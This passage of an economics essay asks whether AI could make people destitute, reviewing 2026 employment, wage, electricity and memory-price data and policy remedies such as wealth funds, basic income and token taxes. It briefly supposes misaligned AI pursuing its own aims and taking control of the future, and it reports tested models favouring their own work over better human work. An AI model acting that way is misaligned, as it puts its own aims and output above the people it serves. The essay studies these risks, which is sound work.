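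A society can also be misaligned even when its AIs are aligned. Duvenaud describes aligning civilization as possibly a second problem, in addition to aligning individual systems. For example, a government might deploy an AI whose instructions are a compromise between officials who want world peace and others who put national interests first. Rival factions keep editing the instructions, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one part of the state while most people permanently lose their influence.

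### What goes wrong in each version of the argument

Three tests help identify the cause when AI leaves people destitute. If an AI did something that its fully informed owner would have rejected, the cause is misalignment. If the owners got an outcome that all of them disliked and could have avoided only by acting together, the cause is a failure to cooperate. If the owners got what they wanted while other people lost their livelihoods, the cause is how income and property are distributed. The table applies these tests to the three versions of the poverty argument.

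| Version | Does the AI obey its owner? | Main cause of destitution |
|---|---|---|
| A few rich owners | Yes | Unjust distribution |
| Law-abiding independent AI | It has no owner | Misalignment with human values |
| An economy that drifts away from human needs | At first | Failure to cooperate, which may lead to misalignment |

If a few rich people own the AIs, better alignment research would not help those left in poverty, because the AIs already do what their owners want. Calling the distribution unjust is a moral judgment. Someone who thinks owners owe nothing to others would reject it, but would still have to agree that the AIs had worked as intended.

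An independent AI that obeys the law is misaligned in the sense that it has its own aims, which don't include feeding people. It may be far less dangerous than an AI that lies or kills, so people might tolerate it. If lawmakers knowingly let it own property, they share the responsibility. If its designers wanted it to be free, it would be doing what they intended, and the fault would lie with their choice and the law.

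Misuse and misalignment can also overlap when an owner knowingly accepts an AI with other aims. The researcher Katja Grace gives the example of Bob, who uses an AI that makes his business flourish but also pursues its own values with resources that he doesn't own or care about. The AI ends up controlling the future, and everyone except Bob is worse off. This outcome requires both an AI with the wrong values and a person willing to accept them.

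The drifting economy is the hardest to classify because its cause can change over time. When boards give up supervision that all of them would like to keep, they are failing to cooperate. If the companies later stop paying their shareholders, they have become misaligned, as Christiano says. But boards could also agree to reserve enough farmland to feed all their shareholders. No board would bargain for people without shares, and the deal could leave them with less land than before.

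## What present data show about work, income and resource prices

Each step from cheap machine work to destitution would affect something economists can already measure, so if the process had started, parts of it would show up in ordinary economic statistics.

| Step | What it predicts now |
|---|---|
| AI does all work more cheaply than people do | Employers hire fewer people for jobs that AI can do |
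| Wages fall below the cost of living | Pay falls in those jobs, and the labor share falls |
| Machines bid up the price of necessities | Things that people and machines both need, such as electricity, chips and land, get more expensive |
| Most people own too little to live on | The poorer half's share of wealth shrinks |
| Nobody with resources supports them | Benefits fall behind the cost of necessities |

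Wealth was very unequal long before AI, and governments of rich countries still spend heavily on people who don't work, so most of the new evidence is about the first three steps. Each of these signs could have a cause other than AI, since employers hire less when interest rates rise and electricity often gets more expensive when natural gas does. The better employment studies therefore compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't, over the same months.

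### Young workers in the United States

In the best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take over or speed up, and divided the occupations into five groups.

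Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three groups. The exposed occupations now have 89 young workers for every 100 they had at the start, and would have 110 if they had kept pace with the others. This shortfall of 19% is up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

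The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not because those already in such jobs became more likely to leave or lose them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from the AI company Anthropic on what people ask its model Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but there was no similar decline where users mostly ask it to help with their own work. Older workers have done better, possibly because AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained through practice.

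These losses are still small compared with the whole labor market. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young people also found more jobs in less exposed occupations, so their total employment was only about 2% lower than in 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The biggest doubt is whether differences in education explain it. In a longer sample, going back to 2018, young people's employment did about 18 percentage points worse in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrinks the difference to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which is small enough that chance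 could explain it. Something other than AI may have reduced employment among young graduates, but the education adjustment could also hide a real effect of AI, because AI is especially good at the work graduates do.

The result may also depend on which employers the data cover. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research, the same three economists say that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and that exposed and unexposed jobs had started to diverge before generative AI was widely used.

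### France and Canada

French data show a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, published by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in October 2026, reports a study by the Banque de France, the country's central bank, and the business school HEC Paris. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The researchers combined official records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs between January 2019 and March 2026 with a survey of how firms use AI. A language model rated each occupation's exposure to AI, taking into account how much expertise, physical presence and human contact the work requires.

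Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include translators and journalists, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap is much smaller for older workers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that young people now get about 75,000 fewer permanent jobs a year in the exposed occupations.

Young people are also leaving exposed jobs less often, so the fall in hiring doesn't mean that 75,000 jobs disappear every year. Departures fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. Suppose an occupation used to hire 100,000 young people a year and lose 100,000. It now hires 72,000 and loses 77,000, so 28,000 fewer people get a new job each year, but the workforce shrinks by only 5,000. The Banque de France also finds no significant difference in total employment between firms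 that use AI intensively and other firms.

In November 2026, Statistics Canada, the national statistics office, reached a more skeptical conclusion, which MoneySense reported under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to the news site Head Topics. An earlier Statistics Canada paper, *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), found that employment had grown at every level of exposure, though more slowly for younger workers. *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA*, from Canada's central bank, finds little sign of a large effect but some evidence that certain people have more trouble finding work in the most exposed occupations.

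### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers count. The American study's main result measures how many people have a job, while the French one measures how many start one. Hiring changes much faster than employment, so the 28% figure for France and the 19% figure for the United States are not directly comparable.

Researchers also ask different questions. If youth hiring falls everywhere, a researcher explaining the whole fall will probably blame the economy, while one explaining why AI-exposed jobs did worse than others may blame AI. Both can be right, and Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their* (2026) describes a Swedish study that found both effects. The overall drop in job advertisements came mainly from a weak economy, but younger people found it increasingly hard to get AI-exposed jobs while employment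 of older workers rose.

Remote work is another possible cause. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million hires and 407 million online job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that it is too early to blame AI, because people can often do the same jobs from home that AI can do. If employers hire fewer beginners for remote jobs because beginners are hard to train from a distance, researchers could mistake this for an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this idea using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. The gap shrank from 18 to 15 points, so remote work may explain some of it but probably not most.

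Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the result in the ADP data, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

Data from Norway make it harder to argue that AI is the main cause. In 2025, 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers in Norway used three methods and found no evidence that AI made young workers particularly vulnerable. However, workers can use AI for help without employers using it to replace new hires, so high use need not mean fewer jobs.

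None of these studies finds that AI has caused a large fall in total employment. Canada's unemployment rate fell by 0.3 percentage points to 6.4% in November 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026).

### Pay and the labor share

In the models of wages, pay eventually falls, and everyone can find work if they accept a low enough wage. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have so far adjusted employment rather than base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. Employers rarely cut the salaries of current staff, so weaker demand for labor often shows up first as fewer openings. A young translator who can't find a job may therefore be worse off than the models imply, even though the pay of translators with jobs hasn't changed.

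The labor share has fallen. In the third quarter of 2025, workers received 53.8% of the income that US businesses outside farming produced, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The figure is below the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give for the whole country, partly because it leaves out the government, where nearly all the income is pay. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2024 that the global labor share was 52.4%, down 1.6 percentage points in 20 years. At that pace, it would take more than 500 years to fall to 10%.

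Much of the American decline happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, before AI could write a usable report, and economists have proposed several other causes. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found that about a third of the apparent fall came from how statisticians estimate self-employed people's earnings, and they identified companies moving work abroad as a likely cause of the rest. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the worldwide fall to cheaper computers and machinery, which encouraged firms to use more equipment and fewer people. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) instead emphasizes the growth of a few very productive companies that spend a small part of their revenue on wages.

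The AI boom could also lower the labor share without AI replacing any workers. If workers receive 54 of every 100 dollars of income, and chip companies then earn 2 dollars more in profit, the labor share drops to about 53% even though nobody's pay has changed. A falling labor share is therefore weak evidence for the poverty argument unless pay or employment is also falling.

In early 2026, the Banque de France asked about 7,000 firms how they used AI. Genre and Parpais report that the firms expect AI to make them more productive over the next three years and to reduce employment moderately, but don't expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If a firm's costs fall and its prices don't, it keeps the difference as profit, and customers who lost their jobs would not get the cheaper goods that are supposed to make up for lower wages. But these are only expectations, and a firm that plans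 to keep its prices may have to lower them once a competitor does.

### Electricity bills

Electricity is the clearest case so far of machines competing with households for something both use. Much of the evidence comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available on the days of highest demand. Every winning plant receives the same price, which customers pay through their bills. When demand grows faster than the supply of plants, the price rises for everyone, including households that use no more power than before.

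For the year that began in June 2024, the price was about $29 per megawatt per day. It jumped to $270 for the following year and hit a cap of about $330 in the next two auctions. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, calculated what the last three auctions would have cost without existing and expected data centers, and concluded that data centers added $23.1 billion, almost half of the total.

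By a rough calculation, if households pay 40% of the extra $7.7 billion a year and the average household has 2.5 people, each household pays about $115 a year, or almost $10 a month. Most families can afford this, but it is a real loss for the poorest, who get nothing in return unless they otherwise benefit from AI. The monitor's figure includes data centers that companies have announced but may never build.

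Data centers don't always raise electricity bills. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser and colleagues, 2025) compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where demand grew more. Much of a bill pays for poles, wires and other equipment that costs about the same however much power flows through it. If a new customer shares that cost and the grid has spare capacity, everyone else can pay less. Bills rise when the new customer needs new power plants or lines, as has happened in PJM's region.

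### Memory chips and land

A few companies make most of the memory chips used in phones, laptops and AI servers. The fast memory that AI chips use takes up about three times as much factory capacity per unit of storage as ordinary memory. When AI companies offer more money, manufacturers switch production to fast memory, which leaves less for everyone else. In December 2025, Micron, one of the three largest manufacturers, announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, so that it could supply larger customers. In February 2026, the research company TrendForce forecast that the contract price of ordinary memory would rise by 90 to 95% in one quarter.

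This matches the third step, in which machines outbid people and nobody breaks a rule. But the shortage is probably temporary. High prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, which takes two or three years, and earlier shortages have ended in gluts. Memory prices, for example, rose steeply until 2018 and then fell by more than half within about a year. Laptops are also less essential than food, and most people can wait a year for a new one.

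Companies can build more chip factories and power plants, so expensive electricity in 2026 doesn't show that energy will always be scarce. But families could face high prices for decades, even as individual shortages ended, if demand kept growing as fast as companies could build.

The supply of land is fixed, but data centers use very little of it. The United States has about 880 million acres of farmland. If it had 5,000 data centers and each took up 200 acres, far more than most do, they would cover an area equal to about 0.1% of that farmland. Solar farms to power them would need more space, but data centers can't have had much effect on food prices so far. They can still matter locally, where a company wants land near a power line and a town wants the same land for homes.

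Investment in machines already accounts for a large part of economic growth. France's statistics office, Insee (2026), attributes a third of US growth in 2025 to business investment in digital services and infrastructure. In Korinek's terms, machines are absorbing more of what the economy produces, though most of this equipment still ultimately serves people.

### Votes against data centers

People can still stop some data center projects. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states, which would restrict construction in different ways. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air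 pollution.

These votes are evidence that people will notice and resist as machines take over resources. Voters acted when data centers were adding a few dollars a month to their bills, long before anyone went hungry, and they defeated some of the richest companies in the world.

However, a company that can't build in one town can try another town or country. A local ban may keep that town's land and water for people without making electricity cheaper, since one grid can serve many states. It also wouldn't help workers whose employers use data centers elsewhere. The voters had power because companies need local permission to build, and a state or national government could remove that requirement.

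### How far AI is from doing all work

AI is improving quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the best score on one software engineering test rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. But solving well-defined problems is only part of most jobs. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks.

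In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. An employer might therefore use AI instead of a contractor for some tasks and still need the employees who decide what to investigate. This fits the employment data, in which employment has weakened for beginners but not for experienced workers. Epoch tested only its own kind of office work, so the result is weak evidence of how AI would do in other fields, such as accounting.

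Forecasters expect a long wait before AI can do all office work. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events, when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These medians still allow a substantial chance of earlier dates, so they don't contradict Barnett's guess of a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years. But wages would probably fall that far only if machines could also do physical work.

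Robots are much less common than chatbots. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025*, factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or roughly one for every 770 workers in the world. The number grew by 9% that year. At that rate, there would be as many robots as human workers in about 77 years, or in about 25 years if the number grew by 30% a year. These comparisons are crude because a robot can work day and night, while most of today's robots can do only one job, such as welding the same part of a car.

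More flexible robots are starting to work outside laboratories. In 2025, the company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had spent 11 months at a BMW factory loading metal sheets into a machine for welding, and had helped to build more than 30,000 cars. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, which is a more direct threat to people who drive for a living. Neither machine could look after a toddler or repair the plumbing in an old house, and AGI in Barnett's sense would have to do both at a lower cost than a person.

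### What early data cannot test

The first step has some support, but only for certain jobs and mainly among people seeking their first job. The second has much less, because base pay has not fallen along with hiring, and labor's share of income began to fall long before companies could use AI this way. Electricity and memory prices show that companies buying resources for machines can outbid people, as the third step requires, but there is no evidence yet of a lasting shortage of land or food. There is also no evidence that AI has made governments less willing to support people, or that it has already left many households without the property they need.

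Even much better data of this kind couldn't settle whether full automation would make people destitute. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then collapse. An economist in that world who studied pay when machines could do 30% of tasks would correctly find that automation had been good for workers so far. Both optimists and many pessimists would therefore expect good wage figures today.

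Bad figures would also be ambiguous, because young people could struggle for several years and then move into new kinds of work, as people have after earlier inventions. DG Trésor, the French treasury's economics department, says researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. A stronger warning would be falling pay at every age in jobs that AI can do completely, along with evidence that people who leave those jobs can't earn as much elsewhere.

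## Measures that would break the chain

People become destitute only if every step in the chain happens, so reliably stopping any one step would prevent it. Economists, AI companies and politicians have proposed measures against every step, from protecting wages to supporting people who have no wages.

### Keeping human work valuable

Engineers can build tools that help nurses or electricians do more, instead of machines that replace them. Korinek calls government efforts to influence this choice *steering progress*. Suppose a warehouse can spend $100,000 on either a robot that replaces two packers or equipment that helps them pack faster, and the robot would bring in $5,000 more profit. A 10% tax on robots would add $10,000 to the robot's price, so the warehouse would buy the equipment and keep the packers.

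The economy then loses the extra $5,000. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that found such losses can be worth accepting when compensating workers in other ways is costly. But officials would have to tell the two kinds of technology apart, and the same language model can help an experienced accountant and replace a beginner. The warehouse could also move to a country without the tax.

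Steering technological progress can delay a collapse in wages but probably not prevent one. Korinek and Lockwood explain that it stops supporting wages once human labor has lost most of its value. Governments could still steer research toward making necessities cheaper, for example by funding work on crops that need less land.

### Reserving land and energy for people

Better crops would help less if machines kept bidding up the price of farmland. Korinek's one-line proposal is a *human reservation*, an "allocation of restricted property rights to humans". This could mean that only people may own certain land, or that its owners may use it only for food and housing. Tenants would need the limit on use, because an owner who could lease a field for a data center would charge a farmer the same rent.

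If a hectare of wheat feeds 15 people, feeding 8 billion takes about 530 million hectares, which is a third of the world's cropland, or about 4% of all land outside Antarctica. A decent diet would take more land. In Korinek's land example, if food needs a tenth of the land, reserving that tenth would shrink the machine economy and its rents by a tenth. Renting the same land at the market price would cost about as much, but reserving it would still protect the food supply if machines could later pay far more for land.

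Owners of reserved land would have a strong reason to fight the rule, because they could earn far more by leasing the land to the machine economy. The US government reserved land for Native Americans and then broke up much of it under the Dawes Act. People who rely on reserved land need enough political power to defend it.

A government could also cap AI's electricity use by auctioning a fixed number of permits to data centers. Data centers would then compete with one another for permits instead of with households for power, and the public would receive the auction money. The country would lose whatever AI would have produced with more electricity. If a data center would pay 30 cents for a kilowatt-hour that is worth 12 cents to a household, giving it to the household instead loses 18 cents of value.

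Singapore paused the building of new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and many developers built in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. The pause eased the pressure on Singapore's grid, but one country's cap on data centers can't hold down the price of fuel or grain, because both trade worldwide. At least the United States and China would have to agree to a cap strong enough to do that, and each would worry that the other was cheating.

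### Spreading ownership

A family with no income can't buy even cheap food. One way to provide an income is *universal basic capital*, which gives every person shares in companies. A 2025 US law created a small version, in which the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. By the time the child is 18, this grows to about $3,400 at a return of 7% a year, or about $112,000 at 30%.

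Shares pay most if AI makes the economy boom, which is also when wages might collapse, so Korinek and Lockwood value them as insurance. But a newly opened share account does little for an adult who loses a job next year. Patel, Korinek and Lockwood also discussed how hard it is to choose the shares, since a leading AI company could fail and an unknown robotics firm could take its place. And if people are allowed to sell their shares, people who need money for food will sell theirs first.

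A public wealth fund avoids early sales by holding the shares for everybody. Alaska's fund, which started with oil money, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. It holds more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident, but the dividend in 2025 was only $1,000. Four dividends would give the family in the apartment $77 a week, less than a quarter of the $350 they are short.

Alaska could pay larger dividends, but since 2016 its politicians have used much of the fund's earnings for the state budget instead of following the old dividend formula. Norway's fund is about three times as large per resident. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or over $9,000 per person, but the money pays for public services rather than individual dividends.

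A fund that pays out 5% a year would need $91,000 per person to cover the family's shortfall. That is about $31 trillion for the whole United States, or nearly a fifth of everything households own. A government could build such a fund gradually by buying shares at the market price with tax revenue, and it would pay much less if it bought them before a boom.

Human ownership could still shrink if AI-run estates saved more than people. An annual tax on the estates' wealth could prevent this. In the saving example, human wealth grows by 6% a year and the estates' wealth by 9.5%, so a tax of 3.5% would stop the estates' wealth from growing faster than people's. If investments earned 30% instead of 10%, the tax would have to be 10.5%. Banning AIs from owning property might not be enough, because trusts and foundations can also reinvest forever.

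Korinek and Lockwood study a more extreme case, in which an AI owns all the capital and spends nothing on people. They compare its capital to a growing tree, because taxing too much of it now leaves less to tax later, though taxing too little leaves people poor in the meantime. In their simplest model, the best tax takes about 4% of the capital a year, a common estimate of how strongly people prefer consumption now to consumption a year later. In a variant with faster growth, the best rate is about 11%. The model has only one representative human, so it doesn't cover how to divide the tax revenue or whether it would be enough to live on.

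### Paying people an income

A *universal basic income* is a regular payment to everybody, whether or not they work. It can help as soon as payments start, and nobody has to prove that AI took their job. Voters would have to accept the taxes, which would be heavy at first, since even $10 a day for everyone would take 23% of the world's present output.

A fixed cash payment fails if necessities get more expensive, and an ordinary inflation adjustment might not help. Suppose the average household spends 40% of its budget on food and housing, and machines double the price of both but cut the price of everything else by 80%. The official price index then falls by 8%, because 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.92. A family with a weekly payment of $350 and $100 in wages could just cover its $450 bill for rent and groceries before these changes. Afterward, the adjustment cuts the payment to $322 while the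 bill rises to $900, leaving the family $478 short each week.

Tying the payment to food prices and rents would solve this, as long as the government could afford the increases. Korinek similarly proposes a *subsistence income*, set by what a person needs to live, and notes that technology may reduce that amount.

Governments can also guarantee the goods themselves. India gives about 800 million people free grain, usually 5 kilograms per person each month. If the price doubles, they still get 5 kilograms and the government pays the extra cost. But a state that has to buy grain on the open market could also be outbid, so the guarantee is much safer if the state controls enough farmland.

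Giving people money lets them buy what they need most, which for a diabetic may be insulin rather than more rice. Officials who hand out goods can also choose badly or steal them. It therefore makes sense to guarantee goods mainly where machines threaten the supply, as with food, basic housing and electricity, and to give people money for the rest.

### Taxes that could pay for support

A government that relies on taxing wages would run out of money just as people needed help. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that such a tax can raise:

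maximum revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much less people work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when workers receive 60% of income, but less than 10% when they receive 10%.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption instead, as long as people still do most of the buying. Suppose the average household buys $2,000 worth of goods a week, and the government adds a 25% tax and shares the revenue equally, so that every household receives $500. The family's necessities now cost $562.50, but the payment and its $100 in wages give it $600. The households that spend the most pay the most tax. The tax would collect little from owners who reinvested nearly everything, and it would raise little overall if machines bought most of what the economy produced.

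Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. If everybody received a fixed share of land rent, the payment would rise when machines bid up the price of land. Land rents are still too small a part of total income to pay for a basic income, but they could become large enough if machines kept multiplying. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax other things in fixed supply, such as radio frequencies, satellite orbits and deposits of rare minerals.

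Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on *tokens*, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. The customer's country would collect the money, so Malawi could tax the use of a model that ran in an American data center, and the company could not avoid the tax by moving the data center.

Companies could still cheat by reporting too few tokens. Irwin and colleagues want cloud computing firms to check the numbers, and tax officials to charge a standard amount when the firms can't. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself, which Irwin and colleagues think is the only method that would work at present. A business that ran an open model on its own computers could avoid the tax entirely unless governments tracked advanced chips.

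The token tax has a bigger weakness as a remedy for lost wages. To avoid discouraging production, it would exempt AI that businesses use to make other products. A bookkeeping firm that replaced its whole staff with AI would therefore pay no token tax. Taxes on computers and robots would reach such firms, but they discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save them for a later stage, when AI systems absorb much of the economy's output.

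Taxes on computers or profits also give companies a reason to move abroad. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits, which makes moving less attractive, but in January 2026 they exempted American companies from its main rules. Powerful countries can also block taxes elsewhere. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, since the European Union, for example, is harder to threaten than a single small state.

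### AI that serves more people than its owner

AI developers could also share the gains without a tax. According to Korinek and Lockwood, a nonprofit whose AI was aligned in the wider sense of serving humanity should follow the same rule as the harvest tax, spending about 4% of its resources on people each year and reinvesting the rest. A company could instead adopt a *windfall clause*, a promise to share its profits widely if they become extraordinarily large. The promise costs the company little today, and no one else has to agree to it.

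Companies can change such promises when they become expensive. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, leaving the nonprofit with about 26% of the company. That stake could still be worth a great deal, but the nonprofit is no longer due all the returns above a cap.

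Generous developers could also fall behind. Suppose two AI companies start at the same size and both grow by 20% a year, but one then gives away 4% of its capital each year. After 20 years, the other is more than twice as large. A law requiring both to give would remove this disadvantage within a country, but not between rival countries.

### What companies and politicians have proposed

In April 2026, OpenAI published a plan that includes taxes on automation, a public wealth fund and safety nets that expand automatically (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund, and a four-day week*, 2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor,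 and suggested a basic income or capital accounts for everyone.

Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further with a bill that would make AI companies with annual sales above $200 million hand over half their stock to a public fund, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The president would appoint the fund's seven board members, subject to Senate approval, and they could use its votes to block company decisions that threatened many jobs. The fund could pay out 5% of its value a year, and Sanders expects a first dividend of about $1,000 per person.

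The fund would start with about $7 trillion, according to figures from Sanders cited in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026). A 5% payout would be $350 billion, so a $1,000 dividend for every American would use nearly all of it and leave little for the housing and health care that the bill also promises. Even this money might not arrive, because the fund could not sell its stock and many AI companies have no profits to pay out to shareholders.

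OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he supported public ownership but not a 50% stake (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership*). In July, Altman was suggesting 5% (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). A 5% stake in the same companies would pay a dividend of about $100 a year. Trump has also spoken in favor of public stakes, and his administration took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

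The Congressional Research Service warned in August that forcing companies to hand over stock could violate the Constitution, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Korinek and Lockwood caution that although a surprise tax on existing capital can't discourage investments people have already made, investors may expect the government to impose another.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A government that earns money from AI companies would lose some of it by restricting them, even if they were replacing workers quickly. The American plans would also give nothing to people in other countries.

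### When to act

Workers can still strike, and governments still need their taxes. Irwin and colleagues therefore want token taxes passed before governments lose their reason to look after people. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxes on AI profits could also weaken the people those taxes support, because the state would depend less on its citizens. Agreeing early on who is entitled to what would at least let people negotiate while they still have labor and taxes to withhold.

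The main argument against early taxes is that they could slow the growth that makes it cheap to support people. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that high taxes drive inventors and innovative companies abroad, and they suggest phasing in the token tax only once AI profits become enormous.

The slower growth caused by a tax would probably matter less than it seems. If a tax reduced growth from 10% to 9% a year, the economy after 20 years would be 5.6 times its present size instead of 6.7 times. At today's prices, giving everyone $10 a day would then cost 4.1% of output instead of 3.4%. If the price of necessities rose as fast as output, growth wouldn't make support cheaper, so there would be even less reason to delay the tax. The case for waiting would be much stronger if taxes drove most of the industry abroad.

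A government can avoid much of this conflict by passing the law now and delaying the tax. For example, payments and the taxes that fund them could start automatically when labor's share of income falls below 45%. Nobody would pay more until then, and people would not have to win a new political fight after losing their jobs.

A later government could still repeal the law. Alaska's constitution protects the money in its fund but not the dividend, and the state's supreme court confirmed in 2017 that politicians could cut the payments. The dividend has depended on each year's budget. An entitlement meant to outlast people's bargaining power would need constitutional protection for the payments as well as the fund. It would also need courts and officials who would still enforce that protection.
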